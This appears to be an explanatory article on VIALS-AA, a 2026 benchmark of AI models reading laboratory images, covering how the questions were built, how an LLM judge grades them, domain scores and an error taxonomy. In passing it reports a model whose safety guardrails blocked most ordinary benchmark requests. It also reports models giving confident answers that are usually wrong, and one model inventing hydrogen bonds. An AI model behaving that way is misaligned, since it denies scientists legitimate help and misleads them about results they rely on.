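# VIALS-AA: the November 2026 test of how AI models read scientific images

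## What Artificial Analysis tested and published

VIALS-AA is a test of how well AI models read images that life scientists interpret in their ordinary work, such as photographs of bacteria growing on plates, stained gels and diagrams of engineered DNA. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and compares AI models, published the first results on 6 November 2026. The 161 questions came from VIALS, a benchmark that another company, Handshake AI, had released in August. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to compare models. Artificial Analysis put each question to each model three times, and its charts cover models from twelve developers.

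Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a setting labelled "high", came first with 64%. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), gives the count as 103 of 161 questions. The score, pass^3, counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts, so Gemini failed at least one attempt on the other 58. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, the paper that introduced Handshake AI's benchmark, describe such questions as straightforward for a scientist trained in the right field.

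### The two companies

Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company and says it has benchmarked more than 500 models. It publishes rankings and offers custom benchmarking through an advisory service. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Melbourne. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, previously worked in consulting, and its backers include the investor Nat Friedman and the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

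Some of Artificial Analysis's customers build the models it ranks. It advertises for staff to manage "client relationships with the companies building frontier AI", meaning the most capable current models, and to work with those companies on unreleased models. It does not name the clients in its job advertisements, but it describes benchmarking that it carries out for leading AI developers, with engineers assigned to deliver it.

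Google probably gave Artificial Analysis early access to the model that won VIALS-AA. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on Google's blog on 28 October. Google opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), four days after Artificial Analysis had published a score for it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already given Artificial Analysis access to an earlier model before its launch in May, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

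None of this is evidence that Artificial Analysis favoured Google. The firm has a good deal to lose if other developers stop trusting its rankings. But "independent" here means only that a model's developer does not run the test or write up the result. The developer may still be a paying client of the company that does.

Handshake AI, unlike Artificial Analysis, supplies expert contributors. Lau and colleagues mention in a footnote that the 31 people who wrote and reviewed the VIALS questions, most of them scientists with doctoral training, came from the Handshake talent network. A company that supplies experts could benefit from a benchmark on which experts do well and models do badly, since the gap is an argument for hiring experts. That interest does not make the questions wrong, but it is a reason to look at how Handshake AI checked them. It also makes a second company's results useful,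 because Artificial Analysis did not write the questions and has no obvious stake in their being hard, and its clients would, if anything, prefer high scores.

### What reading a laboratory image involves

One example that Lau and colleagues print is a routine test of antibiotics. A microbiologist spreads bacteria over a plate of agar, a nutrient jelly, and lays small paper disks on top, each soaked in a drug. The bacteria grow into a cloudy film, but where a drug has worked, a clear circle called the zone of inhibition remains around its disk. Suppose the question is how wide the zone is around one disk.

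The reader of the photograph has to find the right disk and the edge of its clear zone. The edge may be faint, or the zone may run into its neighbour. The reader then has to measure the zone against a scale, such as a ruler in the picture or a disk of known width. The reader also has to know the convention for this kind of image, which is to measure the whole clear circle, including the disk. If the circle is 20 millimetres across and the disk is 6, the right answer is 20. Someone who accurately measured the clear band from the rim of the disk to the edge of the zone would wrongly report 7.

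Other images have conventions of their own:

- In a gel, an electric field has pulled proteins or pieces of DNA through a slab of jelly. Small ones generally travel farther than large ones, so position along the gel stands for size.
- A plasmid map is a diagram of a small ring of DNA. The length of each coloured segment stands for the length of a stretch of the sequence.
- A phylogenetic tree shows descent. Kinship follows the branching lines, and two names printed side by side may belong to distant relatives.
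- In a flow cytometry dot plot, each dot stands for one event that the instrument detected, usually a cell. Its position shows how strongly the cell scattered light or glowed with a fluorescent label.

A model can recognise all of these pictures, describe them well and still misread them. Lau and colleagues stress that a wrong reading may come in fluent, scientifically plausible prose, which makes it hard to notice. This is a practical problem for laboratories, because a researcher who must re-measure every plate to find the wrong answers saves no time by using the model.

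### How a model takes the test

Most models that can attempt such questions are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They process both as tokens, small units that in text are often a word or part of one. Developers charge by the token, so the cost of an answer depends largely on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

Models can answer VIALS questions in two ways. In direct viewing, the model receives the image and the question in a single call and answers without any tools. Lau and colleagues recommend this method, reasoning that a trained scientist can usually answer by looking. Artificial Analysis instead ran the models as agents, which work in a loop and can use tools and see the results before answering. VIALS-AA therefore differs from the recommended test in its method as well as in who ran it. Because the 64% is a score for models with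 tools, the whole difference between it and a direct-viewing score should not be read as progress.

Artificial Analysis ran the models in Stirrup, its own open-source harness. A harness is the software that runs an agent's loop, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The models had tools for running code and inspecting images. A tool call is a single request to use one of these tools, and a turn is one step of the loop, in which the model acts and receives the result.

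In a short run on the antibiotic plate, the model might open the photograph in its first turn, write a few lines of code to crop and enlarge the area around the disk in its second, and open the enlargement in its third. It might then run more code to measure the width of the clear circle in pixels and convert it to millimetres, or it might judge the width by eye. Finally, it submits an answer. The trace is a step-by-step record of the tool calls, the images the model viewed and the answer it gave. Direct viewing leaves no such record, so a wrong answer there gives few clues about where the model was looking.

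The word in brackets after a model's name, as in "Gemini 4 Carbon (high)" or "GPT-6 Astra (max)", is the effort setting, which developers provide to control how much work a model does before it answers. More effort normally means more tokens and a higher cost. The setting can matter about as much as the choice of model, so a score is incomplete without it. On its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine mostly text-based tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on low effort and 58 on maximum. The cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

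The labels are also hard to compare between developers, because each developer names its own settings. One developer's "high" may not mean less effort than another's "max". Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro offered low, medium and high, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so "high" was that model's top setting. The labels therefore do not show that Gemini 4 Carbon won with less effort than its rivals, and it is safest to treat each entry in the VIALS-AA results as a score for one model at one setting.

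### What came out on 6 November

Artificial Analysis published a launch article that gives the scores and cost figures and discusses how different models approached the questions. It also maintains a leaderboard with the current ranking and describes the method in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the page where it documents its tests. The company tests image reading separately from the Intelligence Index, so a model's standing on that index is a poor predictor of its performance on VIALS-AA.

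The remaining part is the most unusual. Readers can step through the traces of several models on five example tasks:

- locating a numbered protein spot on a gel and estimating its molecular weight;
- validating the "fluorescence minus one" controls in a flow cytometry experiment, which are samples that each leave out one fluorescent label, so that researchers can judge where real signal begins;
- reading a plasmid digest, in which enzymes have cut the DNA ring into pieces;
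- counting hydrophobic contacts, the places where water-repelling parts of molecules meet;
- finding a shared ancestor.

Benchmark results are often published only as percentages, but here a reader can also see, for five tasks, which part of the picture a model enlarged, what it measured and, in some cases, where it went wrong. These tasks help readers understand how the models work, but they are a much weaker check on the 64% figure, because they make up about 3% of the benchmark and Artificial Analysis picked them. Checking that figure would require running the test again. That looks feasible, since VIALS is a public benchmark and the code for Stirrup is open, but it would mean paying for three attempts at 161 questions for every model of interest.

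Artificial Analysis labels the scores in the launch article as results as of 6 November and refers readers to the leaderboard for later ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's first place and the other launch results therefore cover only the models that Artificial Analysis had tested by that date. By 20 November, it had reported on two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index at about 17% lower cost per task.

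## How the questions are written and the answers graded

Human experts settled a reference answer to each VIALS question in advance, and a model gets credit only if its answer matches. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that reads the image correctly loses the point. Handshake AI tried to prevent wrong reference answers by having several scientists work on every question separately.

### How a question gets into the benchmark

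A scientist chooses or generates one or more images of a kind they handle at work, then writes a question and supplies an answer. Lau and colleagues wanted questions that require both evidence from the image and scientific knowledge. A question about the colour of a band on a gel would not qualify, nor would one that a biologist could answer without opening the image.

A second expert in the same field, and often a third, then answers the question without seeing the original answer. These attempts took 16 minutes on average, including the time to write a detailed justification. That is rather long for a question meant to be straightforward, although the writing may account for much of the time.

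Another reviewer checks that the image is realistic and understandable, and that the question is clear and answerable from what the reader gets. Reviewers also grade the independent experts' answers and some answers from AI models. They then settle the reference answer and decide whether to accept a range of values. Handshake AI keeps the task only if the independent answers agree with the original answer or the experts reach a consensus in follow-up reviews.

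The follow-up route allows a question to stay in the test even if scientists disagreed about it at first. This is reasonable, since one of them may have made a mistake, but it makes the experts' agreement partly a product of the review. Lau and colleagues do not report how often the first answers differed, how many tasks they dropped, or how scientists would score if they took the test as the models do.

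Some reference answers depend on fine distinctions. In one question, the reader must rank eight samples on a blot by how much of a protein called Nrf2 each contains, marking ties with an equals sign. The reference answer ranks sample 3 above sample 1. Densitometry, which uses software to measure how dark each band is, shows a 5% difference between them. Some trained scientists would probably not see this difference by eye, and they would fail the question if they marked the two samples as tied.

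Of the 31 people who wrote and reviewed the tasks, 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had worked for more than six years as researchers in the life sciences industry. All of them passed a qualification assessment, and they wrote and reviewed tasks only in their own areas. With 31 people across seven named domains, some domains may have had only a few experts, who could share ways of reading images that other scientists would dispute.

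Handshake AI also compared new tasks with existing ones to avoid near-duplicates, and looked for tasks that were already online and so might have been in a model's training data. It surveyed experts about common laboratory work to set a target share for each domain, and encouraged experts in domains that fell short to write more tasks.

### The eight domains

Lau and colleagues chose the domains for their importance in biotechnology and pharmaceutical research. The number of questions in each domain can be calculated from its share of the 161 questions.

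| Domain | Share | Questions | What a scientist reads from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetics | 14.3% | 23 | Which organisms share a recent ancestor, and how far they have diverged |
| Flow cytometry | 14.3% | 23 | What proportion of cells have a given combination of properties |
| Blotting | 14.3% | 23 | Whether a protein is present, how large it is and how its amount differs between samples |
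| Cell counting and quantification | 14.3% | 23 | How many cells or colonies there are, or how much of a dish the cells cover |
| Plasmid maps | 13.0% | 21 | Where the features of a DNA ring lie, how long they are and where enzymes cut |
| Protein structure | 13.0% | 21 | Which parts of a protein touch a bound molecule, and by what kind of contact |
| Molecular structure | 12.4% | 20 | Which chemical groups a small molecule has, and what a reaction changes |
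| Other | 4.3% | 7 | For example, how a trait runs in a family, or the result on a test strip |

Spreading the questions evenly across domains keeps any one kind of image from dominating the total, but it leaves few questions in each domain. In a domain with 23 questions, each one is worth more than four percentage points, so small differences between models within a domain mean little.

Three of these domains need more explanation, because their images are hard to follow without knowing how scientists produce them.

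#### Flow cytometry

A flow cytometer sends cells past a laser one at a time and records the light from each one. Light scattered forwards roughly indicates a cell's size, and light scattered sideways indicates how grainy its interior is. The researcher has usually stained the cells with antibodies, proteins that stick to particular molecules, and each type of antibody carries a different dye. A cell that glows green therefore probably has the molecule that the antibody with the green dye sticks to.

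On the resulting plot, the researcher draws a boundary, called a gate, around a group of dots and counts the dots inside. They may then plot only those cells on new axes and draw a second gate. The events in the first gate are called the parent events of those in the second.

Deciding where to put the boundary is hard because the dyes overlap in colour. Some light from a yellow dye reaches the detector meant for green, so a cell without any green dye can look faintly green. The "fluorescence minus one" (FMO) controls show how large this effect is. In an experiment with four dyes, the FMO control for green contains only the other three. Any green signal in that sample must be background, so the researcher sets the boundary for "green" just above nearly all of it. If somebody mixes up the samples and the green control contains green dye, the researcher will set the boundary far too high and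 miss real green cells.

One VIALS question is about macrophages (immune cells that engulf microbes and debris) in an "M2-like" state associated with tissue repair. The reader has to find the yields of grainy M2-like cells per 100,000 parent events, correct them for background, and subtract the smallest from the largest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 of every 100,000 parent events fall inside the gate in one sample, and 200 do in its control. The corrected yield is 1,300. If the lowest sample has 700 and its control has 250, its corrected yield is 450, and the answer would be the difference between the two yields, 850. For the real plots, the answer is 989. The arithmetic is easy, but a reader can still get the wrong answer by picking the wrong gate or dividing by all events instead of the parent events.

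#### Plasmid maps

Biologists use plasmids, which are rings of DNA, to carry genes into cells. A plasmid map gives the ring's length in base pairs (bp), the units of a DNA sequence, and marks the position of each feature, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance. It often also marks the sites where particular enzymes cut.

A feature that runs from position 2,100 to position 2,960 is about 860 bp long. If an enzyme cuts a 5,000 bp ring at positions 800 and 2,300, it leaves two pieces of 1,500 bp and 3,500 bp. The longer piece runs through the point where the numbering restarts, which is easy to forget when reading a circular map.

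An example question asks which of the coloured features are at least 600 bp long. The reference answer lists three:

- ampR, a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin
- the pUC origin, where copying of the ring begins
- white, a gene from the fruit fly

The reader has to measure every coloured feature against the map's scale. A biologist may remember roughly how long such features usually are, but plasmids often contain shortened or altered versions, so the remembered length may be wrong.

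#### Phylogenetic trees

The tips of a phylogenetic tree are species or samples. Each point where branches join, called a node, stands for a common ancestor. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade. Flipping the branches at a node changes the order of the names but not how they are related.

One question names two bacteria, *Salmonella enterica* and *Yersinia pestis* (the cause of plague), and asks for the most specific named clade that contains both. The reader traces a line back from each name until the two lines meet at a node labeled Enterobacterales, which is the answer. Nodes farther back also contain both species but are less specific.

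A tempting wrong answer is Enterobacteriaceae, a family within Enterobacterales. Microbiologists placed both bacteria in that family until 2016, when a reclassification moved *Yersinia* to another one. Someone who relies on an older textbook instead of the tree can therefore give an answer that is outdated and unsupported by the image.

### Where the images come from

The images come from three sources: unpublished experimental data, scientific software that generates new images, and open-access papers whose licence allows reuse. Lau and colleagues generated some of the trees, plasmid maps and blots with software. These three domains make up about 42% of the benchmark, but it is unclear what share of their images was generated.

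Lau and colleagues say that experts verified the generated images as realistic, but they do not explain why the test uses generated images. One likely reason is that a new image cannot have been in a model's training data. Another is that whoever generates an image knows exactly what went into it, which makes the correct answer easier to establish. A third is that Handshake AI can produce as many images as it needs without waiting for a laboratory to run an experiment or agree to release its data.

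Using generated images seems harmless for trees and plasmid maps, because scientists already make both with software. But a real blot is an image of a physical object and may have smears, bubbles, an uneven background and crooked bands, while a generated blot has only the flaws that somebody thought to include. A model could do better on generated blots than on real ones, or the reverse, and a single score for the blotting domain would hide the difference.

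A different weakness of published images is that a model may have trained on the open-access papers they come from. Handshake AI's check that tasks were not already online can rule out questions copied from a website, but it can't rule out this prior exposure to the images. The advantage is probably small, because the model would still have to answer a new question about the image. Unpublished data avoids the problem, at least until the benchmark is public.

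### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Lau and colleagues tested this by comparing VIALS with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a well-known benchmark. HLE has 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Expert reviewers rated VIALS tasks that other people had written and 118 biology, medicine and chemistry questions from HLE that include images. They rated only tasks in their own fields and did not know which benchmark a task came from.

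| Experts' judgement | VIALS | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| The image looks like real professional work | 63% | 22% |
| They meet this type of image weekly or daily | 33% | 14% |
| Interpreting it has commercial or economic value | 81% | 66% |

The two benchmarks' questions about flow cytometry show the kind of difference the experts were responding to. The HLE question tests whether the reader understands what a flow cytometry graph represents, by showing three simple graphs and asking which antibody stained all the cells. The VIALS question, the one about M2-like cells, requires the reader to extract several values and calculate with them.

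Some HLE questions use the image only to identify something. One shows an organism photographed in Acadia National Park and asks for the length of one of its proteins. Once the reader has recognised the organism, they only need to look up or remember a number.

The survey supports the claim that VIALS is closer to laboratory work than HLE is, but this is a fairly low bar because HLE is an exam that was not designed to resemble laboratory work. The figures for VIALS on its own are less impressive. More than a third of the judgements rated the image as "mixed" or "textbook" rather than clearly professional. Two-thirds of the time, experts said they met the type of image less than once a week, even though they were rating images from their own fields. The tasks can fairly be called "relevant to professional work", but only some of them are "routine".

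The result on commercial value is the weakest of the three. Lau and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed that interpreting the image has real commercial or economic value, in settings "where getting it right matters". People tend to agree with statements put to them this way, which may be why two-thirds of the HLE tasks passed as well. The raters also came from the experts who reviewed VIALS. Hiding the source of each task helps, but someone who has spent weeks reviewing VIALS questions may recognise the style.

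### How the judge decides

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but scientists told Lau and colleagues that they do not want to use AI this way. The questions in VIALS therefore require short written answers. Two correct answers may differ in wording or format, so the grader has to compare their meaning. The original benchmark uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for this. Lau and colleagues say a small, cheap model is enough because it only has to compare two short answers.

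The model under test must put its final answer on a line of its own after the word "ANSWER:". A program extracts whatever follows. If the marker is missing, the attempt counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was good.

The judge then receives the question, the reference answer, the extracted answer and, if the experts set one, a range of acceptable values. It does not see the image, and its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself. A judge that worked out its own answer could overrule the experts without having seen the image.

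The rules are lenient about form. Capital letters, punctuation and the order of an unordered list do not matter, and a scientific synonym is fine if it is equally specific. They are strict about content:

- A number must equal the reference value or fall inside the experts' range. The judge may not add a tolerance of its own.
- A count of separate objects must match exactly. Being off by one is never close enough.
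- A list must have no missing items and no extra ones.
- A term that is broader or narrower than the question requires is wrong.
- A refusal, or an answer such as "cannot determine", is always wrong.

The reference answer to the flow cytometry question is 989 cells per 100,000 parent events. If a model submits "989", the judge accepts it because the number is the same and the question already makes the units clear.

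If another model submits "990 cells per 100,000 parent events", the judge should reject it, even though the units are right and the number is only about 0.1% too high. The question requires an answer to the nearest whole cell, and 990 differs from the correct answer at that precision. The judge should accept 990 only if it falls within an accepted range.

No laboratory would change its plans over a difference of one cell in 989, but counting five objects where there are six is a real mistake. Letting the experts set the tolerance seems better than leaving it to the judge, whose decisions about what was "close enough" would be hard to check. The grades then depend heavily on the experts' ranges, especially for crowded images, where two careful people may well count slightly different numbers of cells. Lau and colleagues do not report how many tasks have a range or how wide the ranges are.

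Sometimes the judge cannot compare the answers without the image. For example, the reference answer may name a sample, such as the cells that received a drug, while the model gives a lane number on the gel. The judge then marks the answer as unverifiable, and the system calls the same judge again with the image attached. The judge may use the image only to match the labels. Well under 1% of judge calls needed the image.

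Human experts graded 4,685 model answers, covering all 161 tasks, to test the judge, GPT-5-mini. It agreed with them 99.9% of the time, differing on about five answers. Because most of the models' answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts most of the time, but nowhere near 99.9%. The result is good evidence that GPT-5-mini applies the answer key correctly. The accuracy of the key depends on the scientists who wrote and reviewed it.

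Lau and colleagues also tried other models as judges. They saw little evidence that judges favoured their own answers, longer answers or a particular style. The check matters because OpenAI makes both GPT-5-mini and some of the models it grades.

### The judge in VIALS-AA

Artificial Analysis uses an LLM judge for VIALS-AA too. The cost figures in its launch article exclude "judge calls", and a trace in the article shows a model's answer next to a reference answer and the word "Pass".

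The questions come from Handshake AI, but Artificial Analysis may not use Handshake AI's judge, since it often changes the judge when it adopts another organisation's benchmark. For GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while the benchmark's creator, Surge AI, uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis gives this as one reason the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. For a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, it replaced a single judge with a panel of three. For HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, it kept the official grading prompt but chose its own model to apply it.

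The 99.9% agreement was therefore measured for GPT-5-mini with Handshake AI's prompt, and may not apply to VIALS-AA. A different judge following the same rules would probably change scores very little. Artificial Analysis grades 483 attempts per model, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean about one misgraded attempt for every two models. A change in the rules could matter more, because a judge that accepted "990" for 989, or five cells for six, would raise scores even if no model had read the images better.

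## What models get wrong when they only look

In August 2026, Lau and colleagues tested ten models on VIALS. The models viewed the images directly, without tools. They prompted each model to act as an expert scientist, study the image carefully, reason briefly and commit to a single answer. Each model attempted each of the 161 questions three times, and its score is its mean accuracy, the share of those 483 attempts that were correct.

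OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first place at 26.5%, or 128 correct attempts out of 483. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 24.4%. Muse Spark 1.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 scored between 20% and 23%, while GLM-4.6V, MiniMax-M3 and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored about 8% to 11%. No model answered as many as 17% of the questions correctly on all three attempts.

Newer models have since superseded these ten. By November, Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as the VIALS-AA results, introduces a separate benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks and lists improvements in GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. The 26.5% is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now. But Artificial Analysis gave its models tools,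 so its scores don't measure how well the newer models read an image in a single call. The August experiment measured this for older models and includes an analysis of their mistakes.

Lau and colleagues ran each model in its developer's default configuration, so some might have scored higher at a higher effort setting. For eight of the ten models, the default included some form of extended reasoning before the answer. The other two, Muse Spark and Mistral Medium, ran in what the researchers call standard inference, which may have lowered their scores.

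Refusals had little effect on the scores. If a request failed, or the model refused or returned nothing, the researchers tried three more times before marking the attempt wrong. This happened on 13 of Muse Spark's 483 attempts, 6 of Kimi K3's and at most 2 of any other model's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has no score because its safety guardrails blocked most of the requests.

### Better at trees than at counting

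The overall scores hide large differences between domains. The table leaves out the "other" domain, which has only seven questions.

| Domain | Best score | Model with the best score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetics | 43.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 34.8% |
| Plasmid maps | 38.1% | Muse Spark 1.2 | 22.2% | 38.1% |
| Protein structure | 33.3% | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15.9% | 33.3% |
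| Flow cytometry | 33.3% | Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Molecular structure | 31.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Blotting | 30.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 30.4% | 15.9% |
| Cell counting and quantification | 21.7% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.9% | 2.9% |

Muse Spark, the extreme case, scored highest on plasmid maps and protein structure but got only 2 of its 69 cell-counting attempts right. Its 13 missing responses cannot explain this. Even if all 13 were in cell counting, excluding them would leave its score there under 4%. A laboratory that picked a model by its overall score could easily end up with the wrong one for its images.

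Smaller gaps deserve less attention. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Muse Spark by nearly nine points on phylogenetics, but that is two questions out of 23. The error bars on Lau and colleagues' main chart show only how much a score might change if the same model answered the same questions again. A different set of 23 trees could shift the score by more.

Even a laboratory that chose the best model for each domain would have got correct answers only about a third of the time.

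One plausible reason trees are easier than cells is that a tree has clean lines and printed names, and the answer is often one of those names. A photograph of cells has no labels to copy. The strict grading of counts probably widens the gap. Neither explanation is complete. Plasmid maps also have clean lines and printed labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than on blots.

### Seven kinds of error

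For each question that a model got wrong at least once, Lau and colleagues assigned one main cause of failure. They used seven categories.

| Category | What went wrong | Share of errors (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quantification error | The model miscounted objects such as cells, colonies or bands | 28.2% to 41.8% |
| Incorrect value or feature selection | It read the wrong value, label, lane or gate | 12.9% to 26.3% |
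| Overlooked evidence | It missed something relevant that is visible in the image | 12.0% to 20.7% |
| Representation misinterpretation | It misread the structure or conventions of a plot, tree or map | 14.0% to 21.8% |
| Quantitative reasoning error | It had the right values but slipped on arithmetic, bounds or units | 3.8% to 10.7% |
| Misapplied scientific principle | It used the wrong scientific rule or technique | 2.3% to 6.4% |
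| Fabricated finding | It reported something that the image does not support | 0% to 4.3% |

The top four categories are all about reading the image, and they account for 83% to 93% of each model's errors.

The paper prints one example of each. In the miscounting example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to count the green-outlined cell objects that lay entirely inside one panel. It ignored the two that touched the edge, as instructed, but counted only five of the other six. The example of a wrongly selected value is the Nrf2 blot, on which four of the ten models called samples 1 and 3 tied.

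In the example of overlooked evidence, the models had to identify which panels in a set of tissue slides show clearly defined blood vessels. The correct panels are B and I. Every model found the vessels in panel I, where a stain highlights them, but almost none reported those in panel B. In the example of a misread representation, the models had to choose a site on a DNA map that would leave a particular block of sequence inside a fragment. Every model chose a site whose tick mark falls within the block, so the fragment would have been missing part of the block.

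The last three categories are rarer:

- Claude Opus 5 calculated the mass of a DNA molecule as 2571.6 daltons instead of 2585.7. Lau and colleagues call this a quantitative reasoning error.
- Mistral Medium 3.5 misapplied a principle, according to the paper, when it counted a hydrophobic contact in a protein diagram as an electrostatic one and answered 2:1 instead of 2:0.
- One model listed the three hydrogen bonds that a question asked for and added three that do not exist. This is the fabricated finding.

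Miscounting is the most common type of error for every model, and it also occurs outside pictures of cells. GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages correspond to 141 classified errors, including 59 counting errors. The cell-counting domain has 23 questions, and each can contribute only one error per model, so at least 36 of the 59 come from other domains, where a model may have to count bands, atoms or the contacts between two molecules.

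### How reliable are the labels?

Lau and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign the categories. They gave it the question, the reference answer, and the failed attempt's final answer and written reasoning, but not the image. In the rare cases where it refused or returned an error, they used GPT-4o instead.

It is hard to determine why a model misread an image without seeing the image. If a model writes that a band sits at 50 kilodaltons (a unit of protein mass) and the reference answer is 70, the classifier can mark the reading as wrong, but it cannot determine whether the band was faint, the model read the wrong lane, or the model found the right band and misjudged its height. The model's written reasoning may help, but the prompt called for it to be short, and it will leave out anything the model failed to notice.

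The classifier also labeled only the first failed attempt at each question, so a model that failed all three attempts for three different reasons contributed one error, the same as a model that failed once. This is a reasonable way to stop the hardest questions from dominating the count, but it means the percentages are shares of failed questions rather than of all wrong answers.

A bigger problem is that the classifier was instructed to focus on the scientific or interpretive error and to avoid generic labels such as "raw perception". The instructions also defined most of the categories as gaps in knowledge. The largest category was published as "visual quantification error", which sounds like a failure of eyesight, but the instructions defined it as "not knowing that scientific rule of counting".

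The paper's own example does not fit this definition. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly applied the rule about objects at the edge, but missed one of six objects. The Nrf2 example also doesn't fit its category, which the classifier's instructions define as not knowing which measurement matters. The four models that called the samples tied were comparing the right bands, but missed a small difference in darkness.

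Two of the examples outside the reading categories look misfiled as well. In the mass calculation, Lau and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5's arithmetic was internally correct. The model had left out a methyl group, a small cluster of atoms in the structure, which accounts for the 14-dalton difference. That looks more like overlooked evidence than bad arithmetic. Mistral Medium was wrong about a residue that the diagram marks with the symbol for a hydrophobic contact, so it seems to have misread or ignored the legend.

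These are only seven examples, and Lau and colleagues may have picked them because they were easy to print. But nobody appears to have checked the classifier's labels systematically. Lau and colleagues tested the answer judge against human experts but report no such test for the classifier. They did ask the classifier to explain each label in enough detail for an expert to check.

The broad finding that most errors arise before the final calculation probably holds despite these doubts, since reclassifying the two doubtful examples would increase the share of reading errors. The finer divisions are much less reliable. For instance, I would not conclude from the table that GPT-5.6 Sol overlooks evidence more often than Muse Spark does.

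### Eyesight or knowledge?

"Reading the image" covers two abilities. A model may fail to detect where a line ends, or it may detect the line correctly but be unable to interpret it. The wrong answer of 7 millimetres in the antibiotic example can come entirely from a gap in knowledge, but a classifier given only the number could easily label it a misreading. This matters to developers because sharper vision would not fix a gap in knowledge, nor would more biology training help a model find the sixth cell.

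On the question about *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered Enterobacteriaceae instead of Enterobacterales. Lau and colleagues attribute the error to the model relying on how close together the names are printed rather than following the branches. But the model may have relied on the pre-2016 classification from its training data and made little use of the tree, and it is hard to tell afterward which explanation is right.

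In another case, the written reasoning does show the cause of the error. On the plasmid question about features of at least 600 base pairs, GLM-4.6V included one because such features are "typically" that long, relying on memory instead of the map.

A better way to separate errors in reading the picture from errors in reasoning is to change what the model receives and see whether its answer changes. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models this way on physics and geometry problems, giving them each problem first with its diagram and then with a correct description written by a person instead. If a model fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description, it could do the reasoning and had trouble with the picture.

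The benefit of a description varied widely. On one set of geometry problems, average accuracy rose from 46.9% with the diagram to 73.2% with the description, but on a set of olympiad problems it rose only from 32.1% to 32.4%. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the description to solve 61% of the problems it had failed with the diagram, while Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had failed. Two models can therefore fail the same kind of question for different reasons, and a single label such as "reading error" would not show the difference.

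Jaiswal and colleagues also found that a misreading often appears later as a different kind of error. When models worked from their own faulty descriptions of a physics diagram, about 40% of cases ended in a calculation error. In geometry, nearly half ended in a misapplied concept. Anyone who judged only the written solution might blame the arithmetic or the theory, which is another reason to suspect the VIALS analysis undercounts reading errors. Unlike Lau and colleagues, Jaiswal's team checked their AI judge's error labels against human ones and found fairly good agreement.

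Their experiment used older models, and it tested physics diagrams rather than gels. It would also be harder to run on VIALS, because describing a blot in words requires deciding which bands matter and which smears are noise, which is much of what biologists are trained to do. A description such as "the protein is present in lanes 2 and 4" would already contain the interpretation.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used follow-up questions instead. In one example, a model gives the wrong native region for a photographed insect. The researchers then ask whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, and the model answers yes. It recognised the moth, so the error comes from either its knowledge of moths or how it retrieves that knowledge. To find out which, they name the moth in the question and ask again. In another example, a model places a Chinese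 palace in the wrong city, and the follow-up shows that it mistook the building for the Forbidden City.

Vo and colleagues ran these controlled tests on four small open models, with questions about celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, among other things. Even with these controls, they warn against treating their categories as the true causes of errors, or assuming that every error has a single cause. The warning applies more strongly to VIALS, because its classifier could use only the model's own account.

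A similar test would be easy to run for the *Salmonella* question. A researcher could describe the tree's branching order in words and ask GPT-5.6 Sol again. If the model changed its answer to Enterobacterales, it had probably misread the picture, and if it still answered Enterobacteriaceae, it was probably relying on memory. Lau and colleagues do not report any such test. Their best evidence that misreading images is a large part of the problem is that most of the models did much better once they had tools for enlarging and measuring the same images. It is still unclear how much of the remaining error comes from missing knowledge.

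### Confident and usually wrong

Wrong answers would do less harm if the models could flag them, because a biologist could then accept the confident answers and check only the rest. Lau and colleagues tested whether the models could do this by asking each one to rate its confidence after answering, from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 5 ("clear interpretation"). They counted 4 and 5 as high confidence.

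No model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right, so a biologist who trusted only those answers would still usually have been misled.

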